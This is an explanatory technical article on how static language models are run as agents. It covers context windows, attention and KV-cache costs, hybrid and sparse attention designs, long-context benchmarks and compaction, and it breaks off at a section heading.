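# Workarounds for static language models: long context, recursive self-querying, simulated rewards and added reinforcement learning

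## What is fixed in a language model and what an agent needs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. After a developer trains and releases the model, its internal numbers, called weights, do not change while people use it. Such a model is called *static* or *frozen*. It also keeps nothing from one use to the next, and it has no goals except those that come from its training and input.

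Companies nevertheless run static models as *agents*, systems that work on a project for hours or days by issuing commands, editing files and acting on the results. To make this possible, developers can enlarge the input a model accepts, store notes outside it, have it call itself on parts of a problem, or give it scored records of its earlier attempts. They can also add reinforcement learning, or training by reward, either in a separate component or in the model itself before release. The limits of each technique depend on what stays fixed in a language model and what a long project requires.

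Suppose a software team gives an assistant a codebase to maintain for a month. The assistant has to fix bugs as users report them, keep the automated tests passing, follow the team's conventions, and move the project from an old database library to a new one. A current model can do any single step, but sustaining the work for a month is difficult.

### Tokens, weights and attention

A language model, as defined in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. In the book's example, the string is "so long and thanks for". A model might put 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the", 0.15 on "your" and 0.08 on "that". To write text, software draws one word at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the string and runs the model again. If the draw gives "all", the model might then put 0.77 on "the".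 The probability of the continuation "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication gives the probability of a whole paragraph, or of a command to a computer.

The units are really *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, each with its own number. *Tokens*, a lesson from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, splits "The tokenizer rocks." into five tokens: "The", "token", "izer", "rocks" and the full stop. The vocabulary of tokens is fixed once training ends. Prices and input limits are based on the number of tokens.

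The model calculates these probabilities from its input, and the weights are the constants in that calculation. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. In *pretraining*, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of real text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the later stages, in which developers first train the model on examples of good answers and of instructions carried out, then adjust it towards what people prefer or what automatic checks confirm. They stop adjusting the weights before people start using the model.

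Most large models share a design called the transformer, whose central operation is *attention*. Inside the network each token has a list of numbers that represents its meaning in the passage, and attention updates each list by blending in the lists of other tokens. A lecture at the engineering college Rose-Hulman (2025) works through a tiny input made of "The", "cat", "sat" and an end marker. For "The", the calculation gives a share of 0.311 to the token itself, 0.278 to "cat", 0.225 to "sat" and 0.186 to the end marker. The first numbers in the four lists are 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so their weighted average, 0.537, becomes the first number in the new list for "The". A model that generates text does the same with one restriction: each token draws only on itself and on earlier tokens. The network works out the shares afresh for every input, using weights that stay put. (Serving software usually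 stores part of this work on earlier tokens, in what engineers call the KV cache, to avoid repeating it for each new token.)

### A function that keeps nothing between calls

The *context* is the text a model receives in one call, including its own earlier output, and the *context window* is the largest context it accepts. With the weights fixed, only the context affects the model's output probabilities, so the same context yields the same probabilities. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from context to output. Two identical calls can still produce different text because software draws each token at random according to these probabilities.

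According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the API is stateless by default, so a program has to send the full conversation history with each request. A programmer can write the model's earlier replies by hand, and the model continues the invented conversation as it would a real one with the same words. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. Both companies offer to store the conversation on their own servers, Anthropic through a trial feature whose threads expire five minutes after the last request. The stored conversation is still only text for a later context, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses as input again.

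The static model is therefore one part of a larger product. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the weights behind a model ID never change and that any update ships under a new ID. The guarantee does not cover the software around the weights, such as the safety classifiers and the code that samples tokens, and changes to that software occasionally alter behaviour slightly. A product may also save text. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, lets Claude create and edit files that persist between sessions. Companies also replace old models with new ones, although Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released. If the maintenance assistant does better in week four than in week one, the cause may be a new model behind the same product name or a file of notes that is now included in its context, neither of which changes the weights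 used in week one.

Text alone can change what a frozen model does, sometimes a great deal. A model that receives two solved examples of a task often does better on the next case, and researchers call this *in-context learning*. Jurafsky and Martin define it as learning that improves performance without gradient-based updates to the model's parameters. The examples change the context and therefore the activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes on the way to an output. Jurafsky and Martin cite research in which demonstrations with wrong answers still helped, and they suggest that examples help mainly by conveying the task and the format of the answer. Researchers disagree about whether such improvement counts as learning. The first concern for the maintenance assistant is that the improvement ends when the examples leave the context.

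### The harness and its loop

A language model only maps text to text, so it cannot run a test or open a file by itself. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) conclude in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a model becomes an agent only inside software that supplies at least a memory to carry information across calls and tools to act with. This software, called the *harness*, is ordinary code that builds the model's context, runs its tools and calls it again. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

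1. The harness builds the context from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts such as the current folder, and the user's request.
2. It sends the context to the model.
3. If the output asks for a tool, for instance a command that lists files, the harness runs the tool.
4. It appends the request and the result to the context and goes back to step 2.

The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool request. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop through a bug fix in another harness, Qwen Code. The model first generates a request to run a failing test, and the harness runs it and appends the error. The model then generates requests to read the relevant source files, make an edit and rerun the test, until everything passes. Every call includes the entire history so far because the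 model has no other access to its earlier outputs.

The context therefore grows with each step, and Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a loop in which the harness checks the context's length after every tool result. If the length passes a threshold, the harness performs *compaction*, replacing the long context with a shorter summary so that work can continue. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four necessary elements: the loop, the tool interface, context management of this kind, and controls such as limits and verification.

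The model still has no memory of its own. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the agent's continuity comes from a log of every event in a session, stored outside both the model and the harness. When a harness crashes, a new one starts, reads the log and resumes from the last event.

Harness design can change results considerably even when the model stays the same. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison on 50 mobile programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 completed one task (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another, though the two runs did not have matched computing budgets. In a better-controlled comparison of 169 tasks in the same article, a package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. However, more harness engineering does not reliably improve results. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases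 of Qwen Code on 50 bug-fixing tasks with the same model. They found no statistically significant gain in bugs fixed, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a change in the score may come from either.

### The agent as a policy

Reinforcement learning supplies the vocabulary for describing what such a system does and how it might improve. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *reward* is a number that follows an action and measures how good the outcome was. The *return* adds up the rewards from one step onwards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

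G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A *value function* estimates the total future reward from a situation, or from an action taken in it. Suppose the maintenance assistant gets a reward of 1 when the tests pass and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. A fix that succeeds on the third step has rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.81. If half the attempts from a starting point succeed on the third step and the rest never do, the value of that starting point is 0.405. With an accurate value function, the assistant could identify a promising line of work before any test had passed.

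For a language model, the situation is whatever the context contains. *From Novice to Expert* (2024) writes it as the system prompt followed by all past observations and actions, which is what a harness assembles. An agent's action is then a draw from the policy:

a ~ π_θ(a | C)

Here θ stands for the weights and C for the context. The action a is a string of tokens, such as a reply or a command, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as in "all the" above. The state of the world is larger than C. The codebase may have thousands of files, for example, and C holds only the few that the harness has opened. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the agent's task as partially observable, which means the agent gets observations of the environment but never its full state.

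The formula contains no reward or goal. A frozen model has a policy, but nothing in it moves that policy towards higher returns. A goal has to enter through C, as an instruction, or through θ, as a tendency learned in training. Each technique for making a model more agent-like acts on a specific part of the formula.

| Technique | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Long context window | C can be larger |
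| External memory | Software edits C, moving text out to storage and back in when it is relevant |
| Recursive self-querying: a model calls itself, or another model, on parts of a task or input | Many separate contexts, C₁, C₂ and so on, replace one large C |
| Self-prompting on simulated rewards: a model, instead of the environment, scores each attempt | C fills with past attempts and their scores |
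| Attached module | A separately trained component with its own weights, φ, selects, advises or routes actions while θ stays fixed |
| Reinforcement learning before release | Training sets θ, which then stays fixed |
| Continual learning: lasting skill or knowledge gained in use, without loss of the old | θ changes during use |

Long windows, external memory, recursion and self-prompting do not change the model's trained parameters. Anything they add must reach the model as text that fits in a window. An attached module can learn from rewards during a project, but this improves only φ. Reinforcement learning before release changes the policy itself. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a typical formulation, in which θ starts at the values of a pretrained language model and is then trained to maximise the expected discounted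 return. After release, however, the model works on the team's codebase with whatever habits it learned in that training. Continual learning is the alternative to the other techniques because it does not keep the model static. Products combine several of these techniques, and developers also train models for particular harnesses, which makes the distinction between θ and the software around it less clear.

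### Four tests and a month of maintenance

Plaat and colleagues define agentic language models as agents that take in natural language, reason to reach decisions and act autonomously to achieve specific goals. They also cite an older criterion, that an agent is a system which would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Neither definition fixes how long a goal must hold or an adaptation must last, and a month-long project turns on both. Four tests are more concrete:

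- **Keeping relevant information.** A fact from early in the work still shapes an action much later, when it matters.
- **Pursuing a goal over many steps.** The system keeps working towards an end through interruptions and side tasks.
- **Improving from feedback and retaining the improvement.** A correction changes later behaviour, including behaviour after the correction itself has left the context.
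- **Revising a plan when circumstances change.** New information leads the system to drop or alter steps that no longer make sense.

With only the basic loop, the maintenance assistant's harness appends every result to the context. If the assistant makes 200 tool calls a day and each adds 2,000 tokens, the context grows by 400,000 tokens a day and fills a million-token window on the third day. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that performance degrades well before the hard limit. When the window is full, the harness opens an empty context and the assistant starts from nothing. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company's description of this problem: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

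On day two, a maintainer explains that an odd-looking function must stay as it is because a customer's system depends on it. By day four, the assistant no longer has that explanation, so it mistakes the function for a bug and changes it.

The move to the new database library fares somewhat better because the codebase persists between sessions. A model that opens the right files in a new session will find half of them converted and may infer that a migration is under way. But it has no record of why the team wanted the change, which files were tricky or what order to convert them in. If the day's first request is about an unrelated bug, nothing in the context points to the migration.

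Feedback is lost soonest. Suppose a reviewer rejects an assistant's patch because the team wants a test with every fix. The assistant includes tests for the rest of that session because the reviewer's comment is in the context C. In a new session a few days later, the comment is no longer in C, so the assistant omits tests again and the reviewer writes the same comment. The rejection worked as a reward in the everyday sense, but it did not change the weights θ.

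On day fifteen the team finds a security flaw in the new library and decides to use a different one. A capable model may well switch immediately if the plan and the announcement of the change are both in its context. But if the announcement came in yesterday's session, the model in today's session keeps converting files to the abandoned library, because the half-converted code is its only evidence of what the team wants.

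## Long context windows: cost and usable length

In the maintenance example, the assistant filled a million-token window on its third day. The most direct remedy is a larger window, which keeps more of the project in context. But larger windows take a lot of computation and memory, and models tend to use a long context less reliably than a short one.

### The cost of full attention

To work out how large a share each token gets in attention, the network computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* for every token, each of them a list of numbers. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and averages the values using those shares. Lian, Zhai and Liu (2026), in *REFINEKV*, write this as:

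αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

o = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, d is the length of a key, αᵢ is the share for token i, and o is the output. Engineers call this *full attention* because it includes every earlier token. A model repeats the calculation in dozens of layers, and each layer contains many parallel units, called *heads*, with their own queries.

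To read n tokens, each attention head makes one comparison for the first token, two for the second, and so on up to n for the last. The total is n(n + 1)/2, which grows roughly as n². A context of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million comparisons per head. A context of one million tokens is 100 times longer but needs about 500 billion comparisons, 10,000 times as many. When the model writes, each head makes only n comparisons for each new token, so the attention computation per token grows in proportion to n.

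Each token also passes through the rest of the model's weights, which takes an amount of computation that does not depend on n. In a model with 70 billion weights, 60 layers and 64 query heads of dimension 128, the weights take about 140 billion operations per token, and attention takes about 2 million for every token already in the context. Attention therefore takes as many operations as the weights at about 71,000 tokens, and 14 times as many at one million. It is a small part of the computation in a short chat but most of it in an agent's long history.

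Memory is the other expense. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so software stores them in the KV cache. The size of the cache in bytes is:

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. With 60 layers, 8 KV heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number, one token takes 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes, or about 246 KB. A million tokens take about 246 GB, while the model's 70 billion weights would take only 140 GB at the same precision. Every user with a long conversation also needs a separate cache. Bocharnikov, Ermakov and colleagues (2026) point out in *KV Cache Offloading for Context-Intensive Tasks* that a server can therefore fit fewer conversations in memory at once, which drastically reduces how much text it can process.

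With full attention, the model also has to read the whole cache for every token it writes. Chips that together read 5 terabytes per second would take about 49 milliseconds to read a 246 GB cache, which limits the model to roughly 20 tokens per second, not counting the time for other work.

### Sharing and compressing the cache

Developers can shrink the cache by reducing any term in the formula. The example already uses *grouped-query attention*, in which its 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. If every query head had its own set, a million tokens would take nearly 2 terabytes. In *multi-query attention*, all the query heads in a layer share one set, which reduces the cache to about 31 GB. Sharing does not reduce the number of comparisons, since each head still compares its own query with every key.

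*Quantisation* stores each number less precisely. Using one byte per number instead of two cuts the cache in half, and Bocharnikov and colleagues note that this is already common in commercial systems. Software can also delete entries that seem unimportant, called *eviction*, but this is riskier. For each query, Lian and colleagues selected the entries that received the most attention until they accounted for 90% of the total. A single query needed 17.6% of the cache on average, but all the queries together needed 96.4%. Almost every entry matters to some query, so no small fixed subset works for all queries.

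*Offloading* avoids permanent deletion by keeping the full cache in slower, cheaper memory and loading the entries that the software predicts each step will need. In published tests these methods lose little or no accuracy, but Bocharnikov and colleagues found that the tests mostly require a model to find one or two facts. They built a harder test, Text2JSON, in which a model extracts between 3 and 20 records from a document of about 20,000 tokens. One method, ShadowKV, loads 1.56% of the tokens by default and compresses the keys heavily. With that compression, it was less accurate than full attention even when it loaded ten times as many tokens. It came close to full attention when the compression was removed, but it had to load 5–10% of the tokens to do so. The main problem was predicting which entries each step needs. A simpler method that quantised the keys and didn't group tokens came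 close to the accuracy of full attention.

Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, explain why a cache can be hard to compress even when attention looks concentrated. A few tokens may have large shares of the attention while thousands of small shares make up most of the total. In one idealised case, the scores before conversion to shares follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The number of large shares grows only with the logarithm of the length, yet keeping 90% of the attention takes about 61% of the tokens, so the cache shrinks by a factor of just 1.6. The number of entries needed depends on how quickly the scores fall from the highest-ranked token to the lowest. A fixed number is enough at any length if the scores fall faster than the logarithm of the rank, but the number has to grow with the context if they fall more slowly. Yang and Li also fitted a model's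 profile at 4,000 tokens and used it to predict the requirement at 128,000, but were off by a factor of more than 1.5. A developer therefore cannot safely set a cache budget for long contexts from tests on short ones.

### Sparse attention and hybrid models

*Sparse attention* compares each query with a selected set of tokens instead of all of them. If the set has a fixed size k, the main calculation for a new token no longer grows with n. Gao, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *HySparse* that most such methods still keep the full cache in memory, because a token that is unimportant now may become important later.

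Some layers don't need most of the cache. *Sliding-window attention* looks only at the most recent tokens, often just 128, so its cache stops growing once the window is full. *Linear attention* replaces the stored keys and values with a fixed-size running summary, updated at each token. Both keep the computation per new token constant as the text grows. However, a sliding-window layer has no direct access to older text, and a fixed-size summary cannot hold every detail of a million tokens. Developers therefore build *hybrid* models, in which some layers use these designs and others keep full or sparse attention.

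Most leading open models are now hybrids. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) lists Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K3 as hybrids with linear attention, Gemma4 and MiMo-V2 with sliding windows, and GLM-5.3 and MiniMax-M3 with sparse attention. In the paper's experiments on small models of up to 3 billion weights, sliding-window hybrids trained on texts of 4,000 tokens handled longer texts better than linear-attention hybrids did. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the linear-attention hybrids did better.

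How much accuracy a hybrid loses depends on how many full-attention layers it keeps. Gao and colleagues at Xiaomi trained one version of a model with 80 billion weights and 49 layers using full attention throughout, and another using full attention in 5 layers and sliding windows in the other 44. The hybrid scored 54.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 61.8 for the full-attention version. On DROP, a reading test, it scored 47.8 compared with 56.7. In a smaller model with full attention in one layer out of four, the loss on MMLU disappeared, but the DROP score still fell from 53.1 to 43.8.

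The third version, HySparse, recovers almost all of the loss with only five full-attention layers. Each full-attention layer computes exact scores for all tokens, and the layers after it reuse those scores to choose 1,024 tokens, in blocks of 64, which they read from that layer's cache. They also keep their own small sliding window. HySparse scored 62.2 on MMLU and 56.5 on DROP, level with full attention, and its cache was nearly ten times smaller.

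### How DeepSeek-V4 handles a million tokens

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two open models with million-token windows. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both models alternate between two types of attention layer, each of which stores compressed entries instead of one entry per token.

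*Compressed Sparse Attention* (CSA) combines compression with selection:

1. It merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one. The merged entry is a weighted average, with weights that the network learned in training, and it also draws on the preceding four tokens so that neighbouring entries overlap.
2. A small component called the lightning indexer scores every merged entry for its relevance to the current token.
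3. The layer keeps the highest-scoring entries, 1,024 in V4-Pro and 512 in V4-Flash.
4. It runs attention over those entries and over the uncompressed entries of the latest 128 tokens.

The indexer's score for merged entry s and current token t is:

I(t, s) = Σₕ wₕ · ReLU(qₕ · Kₛ)

Each of the indexer's 64 heads multiplies its query qₕ with a compressed key Kₛ, ReLU sets negative results to zero, and the weights wₕ determine how much each head counts. This resembles ordinary attention but takes much less compute, because it uses shorter lists of numbers and only 4 bits per number.

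*Heavily Compressed Attention* (HCA) merges every 128 tokens into one entry. This leaves so few entries that the layer can attend to all of them, again together with the latest 128 tokens. HCA layers keep a coarse view of the whole context, which complements the detail that CSA layers retrieve from a few places.

At one million tokens, an HCA layer has about 7,800 compressed entries and a CSA layer has 250,000. In each CSA layer, V4-Pro attends to only 1,024 entries, which represent about 4,100 tokens, or 0.4% of the context. The indexer still has to score all 250,000, so the computation for each new token grows with context length, but far more slowly than under full attention.

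DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2, and that V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. V3.2 already used sparse attention, and V4-Pro uses more weights per token, so attention computation fell by a larger proportion than total computation. The cache is about 2% of the size it would be with the grouped-query attention in the worked example above, which has 8 KV heads of dimension 128 at 2 bytes per value. For V4-Pro's 61 layers, that is roughly 5 GB instead of 250 GB.

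The effect of this compression on accuracy is less clear. On LongBench-V2, a test of long-document understanding, the base version of V4-Pro scored 51.5 and V3.2 scored 40.2. But V4-Pro is also larger and was trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attention design. *DeepSeek-V4* reports no scores for an otherwise identical model that uses full attention.

### HySparse2 and the cost of reading

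Agents read far more than they write, since a command of a few words can return a file of thousands of lines. *HySparse2* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) redesigns HySparse to reduce the computation needed for this reading phase, called *prefill*. The first 25 of the model's 49 layers process the incoming text and supply everything needed to build the cache for the other 24, so those later layers can stay idle until the model starts to write. In the paper's configuration, only one layer runs full attention during prefill.

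At a million tokens, HySparse needs 2.92 times as much prefill computation as HySparse2, and a sliding-window hybrid with nine full-attention layers needs 5.02 times as much. The hybrid's cache takes 12.09 GB and HySparse's takes 6.72 GB, while HySparse2 needs only 2.69 GB. The cache formula accounts for nearly all of the 2.69 GB. Five full-attention layers, each with one KV head of dimension 256 and 1 byte per number, take 2,560 bytes per token, about a hundredth of the 246 KB in the worked example.

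HySparse2 also selects individual tokens instead of blocks of 64. Block selection did clearly worse on harder retrieval tasks, although earlier tests had shown no substantial disadvantage. When both versions selected 1,024 tokens, individual selection raised the score on RULER-v2, a set of retrieval and question-answering tasks, from 49.56 to 56.13. On GraphWalks, which requires a model to follow links through a graph, the score rose from 29.38 to 34.92.

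After further training, the full HySparse2 design scored 58.45 on RULER-v2 at 256,000 tokens, compared with 32.61 for HySparse and 35.74 for the sliding-window hybrid. Its results on general tasks were mixed. It scored almost five points lower than HySparse on DROP and about two points lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but about two points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Wei and colleagues trained these models on about 600 billion tokens, far fewer than the 33 trillion used for V4-Pro, so the trade-offs could differ in a full-scale model.

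### Effective context and context rot

A model that accepts a million tokens may not use them well. Its *effective context* is the length up to which it performs a given task reliably, which is often shorter than its window. *Context rot* is the loss of quality as a context gets longer, even when it still fits in the window. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, argue that a model has no single effective context, because performance on harder tasks declines at shorter lengths. They sort tasks by how the work required grows with input length.

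In S-NIAH, short for "single needle in a haystack", the model has to find one phrase or number in unrelated text. There is only one fact to find however long the text is, so the amount of work stays constant. The maintenance assistant does this kind of task when it looks up why a certain function must stay as it is.

The work OOLONG requires grows in proportion to the length of the input, because the answer depends on nearly every line. Similarly, an assistant counting how many of a month's bug reports concern each part of a program has twice as much to classify and count if the number of reports doubles.

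Zhang and colleagues derived OOLONG-Pairs from OOLONG. Its 20 questions ask for all pairs of entries that meet some condition, so the work grows quadratically with the number of entries. A context with 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs, and one with 2,000 contains almost 2 million. Finding every pair of duplicate functions in a codebase is a similar task.

Zhang and colleagues ran all three tests on GPT-5, a model from 2025 with a window of 272,000 tokens. It did well on S-NIAH as the input grew. On OOLONG it scored 44.0 with inputs of 131,000 tokens. On OOLONG-Pairs it scored 0.1 out of 100 with inputs of only 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of its window. (The team used the same tests to show gains from recursive self-querying.)

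### What OOLONG measures

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in two parts. The synthetic part takes short texts from existing classification datasets, such as positive or negative reviews, and gives each one a date and a user number but leaves out its label. The model must answer questions about the whole collection: which label is most common, how one user's entries are distributed, or whether a label became more frequent after a certain date. The inputs range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. Numerical answers earn partial credit of 0.75 to the power of the error, so an answer of 40 scores 0.56 when the correct answer is 42.

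The other part uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons for hours at a time. The questions are about dice rolls and spells, and the answers come from records that fans compiled by hand. Episodes average 55,000 tokens, and the longest inputs combine 24 episodes, or about 1.3 million tokens.

Most of the models that Bertsch and colleagues tested scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. The individual judgments are easy, since two modest models both misclassified at most 0.635% of the texts in any dataset, and the researchers removed those texts. Their analysis attributes the failures to finding and combining the relevant items rather than labelling them.

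### Current windows and scores

A window of about a million tokens is now standard among leading models. The developer page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists one million tokens, with up to 128,000 for output. Both DeepSeek-V4 models accept one million tokens, and DeepSeek tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same length.

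Developers most often report long-context ability using MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model is given a long conversation in which the user asks for many pieces of writing and makes the same request several times. It then has to reproduce a particular response, such as the second poem about a given subject. The eight-needle version contains eight similar responses to the same request. The test is harder than S-NIAH because the wrong answers closely resemble the right one, but the number of relevant passages does not grow with the length of the conversation.

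OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a large improvement on this test over the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude, Agentpedia relays GraphWalks results from Anthropic's own documentation. In GraphWalks, the context is a long list of links between points. In the breadth-first version, the model starts at one point and must work out which others it reaches after a given number of steps.

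| Model | Test | Score at shorter length | Score near one million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2, eight needles | 100% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2, eight needles | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, breadth-first | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, breadth-first | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) |

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the persistent problems with long context. That seems fair for retrieval, since a model with these scores will very probably find the explanation about the odd-looking function if it is anywhere in the window. The GraphWalks results give more reason for caution. At one million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 when it only had to list the points that link directly to a given one, which takes a single pass through the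 list, but 79.4 when it had to follow links over several steps. So performance still depended on the kind of task in 2026, although the very low scores on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs belong to models from 2025 and probably understate what newer ones can do.

DeepSeek compared three models at one million tokens using MRCR and CorpusQA. CorpusQA asks questions about a large body of documents and is closer to real use. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.9 on MRCR and 71.7 on CorpusQA, V4-Pro scored 83.5 and 62.0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.3 and 53.8. All three scored about 21 to 23 points lower on CorpusQA. These MRCR figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's because the two companies report different versions of the test. V4-Pro's retrieval was stable up to 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of its window, and declined visibly beyond that.

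### Why performance falls with length

One proposed cause is that attention becomes diluted. Tokens' shares of attention always add up to 1, so each additional token reduces the others' shares. Suppose one relevant token has a raw score 10 points higher than each of the others. In a context of n tokens, its share is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + n − 1), which is 69% with 10,000 tokens but 2% with a million. The token's lead has to grow with the logarithm of n to keep its share the same.

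Yang and Li prove a version of this. In their model, a relevant token can rank among the highest-scoring ones while its share of attention shrinks towards zero as the context grows. Cutting off the low-scoring tokens then helps retrieval by removing noise but hurts when the answer depends on the whole text. The evidence from real tasks is weaker. Yang and Li found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between exact attention and the cut-off version on retrieval and aggregation tasks. Liu and colleagues got better results on long inputs when they scaled up the scores with the logarithm of the length, but they also restricted some of the attention to nearby tokens, so the gain does not come from scaling alone.

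Another explanation is that long texts contain distances between tokens that did not occur in the shorter texts a model was trained on. Most transformers encode a token's position by rotating its query and key by an angle that depends on its place in the text. Liu and colleagues found that models handled unfamiliar lengths better when some layers had no position encoding at all. They also limited the position-dependent layers of a linear-attention hybrid to a local window. The model then found every needle in a simple test at 64,000 tokens, 16 times its training length. Position clearly matters in these small models, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V4's retrieval declined past 128,000 tokens even though it was trained on sequences of up to a million.

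Irrelevant material also makes the right passage harder to find. Wei and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text in records of agents at work. As the context grew, predictions improved for words that depend on distant context, because more of the relevant information was available, but got worse for the agents' own reasoning, commands and replies. Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to the extra turns and tool outputs that separate the useful evidence from the point where the model needs it. An agent's history is full of irrelevant material, such as old error messages and outdated versions of files, so tests on tidy documents may overestimate how well an agent will do with the same number of tokens.

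Current models usually write out intermediate reasoning before answering, which helps greatly at long lengths. On MRCR at a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 44.7 without reasoning and 83.3 with it. Raising reasoning to the maximum setting added only 0.2 points. On tasks that depend on every line, however, reasoning can use up all the available tokens. Bertsch and colleagues examined 2,400 reasoning records from DeepSeek-R1, an older model that scored below random guessing on the synthetic part of OOLONG. The model gave no answer in 56.3% of them, and 75.7% ended mid-sentence, apparently because it had tried to label every entry in turn and run out of tokens.

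GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, showed a milder form of the same problem. A higher reasoning setting improved its scores on short inputs, made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens and slightly lowered them at 256,000. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that a model has room to write down a label for every entry when the input is short, but not when it is long. They also note that software could avoid this problem on the synthetic questions by calling a model separately for each entry and counting the labels with ordinary code.

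## Memory kept outside the window: summaries, notes and retrieval

Irrelevant history makes a long context less reliable and more expensive, so developers keep much of an agent's history outside it. Compaction replaces old text with a summary. The model can also write notes to files and read them later, or the harness can save everything in a store and search it for relevant passages, which engineers call *retrieval*.

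With summaries, notes and retrieval, the model sees only what it or the harness wrote down and later selected. An old message in a long window is still there in full, though the model may give it little attention. With external memory, a fact can go missing because it was never recorded, because a later edit removed it, or because it wasn't brought back into the context when needed.

Engineers often compare this arrangement to an operating system, an analogy that comes from MemGPT, a 2023 system by Packer and colleagues. An operating system moves data between a computer's small, fast working memory and its large, slow disk. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemGPT as moving information in and out of the context window in much the same way.

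### Compaction

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes an automatic version that runs on the company's servers:

1. The server compares the number of input tokens with a trigger, which is 150,000 by default and can't be lower than 50,000.
2. When the input exceeds the trigger, the model writes a summary of the conversation so far.
3. The server stores the summary in a special block, and the model continues from there.
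4. On later requests, the server drops everything before the block.

The default prompt asks the model to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." By default, compaction starts far below a million tokens because it is also meant to keep the model focused. Other developers wait longer to compact. In an example from *Compaction*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, the agent compacts at 90% of its window.

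At 2,000 tokens per tool call, the maintenance assistant would reach Anthropic's default compaction trigger after about 75 calls. In a day of 200 calls, it would compact its context two or three times.

Developers have some control over what is kept after compaction. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, an application can choose when to request a summary and can keep the most recent turns word for word. It can also replace the default prompt if the summaries keep omitting something important. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reloads some material from disk after compaction. According to Anthropic, it rereads the project's main instruction file and up to five of the most recently modified files that the agent had read or edited. If one of those five is longer than 5,000 tokens, only its path is restored. An instruction given only in conversation is not reloaded from disk,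 so it is lost if the summary omits it.

OpenAI offers a similar service in which the developer sets the threshold. The service encrypts its summary, so a team cannot directly check whether a particular warning is still in it.

Software can also shorten the context without a summary. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a rule that clears older tool results, such as file contents, once the context passes a threshold. The assistant can reopen a cleared file, so clearing tool results is safer than clearing conversation, which may include an explanation that a maintainer gave in passing and that the assistant could not recover by reopening a file.

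### A detail dropped by a summary

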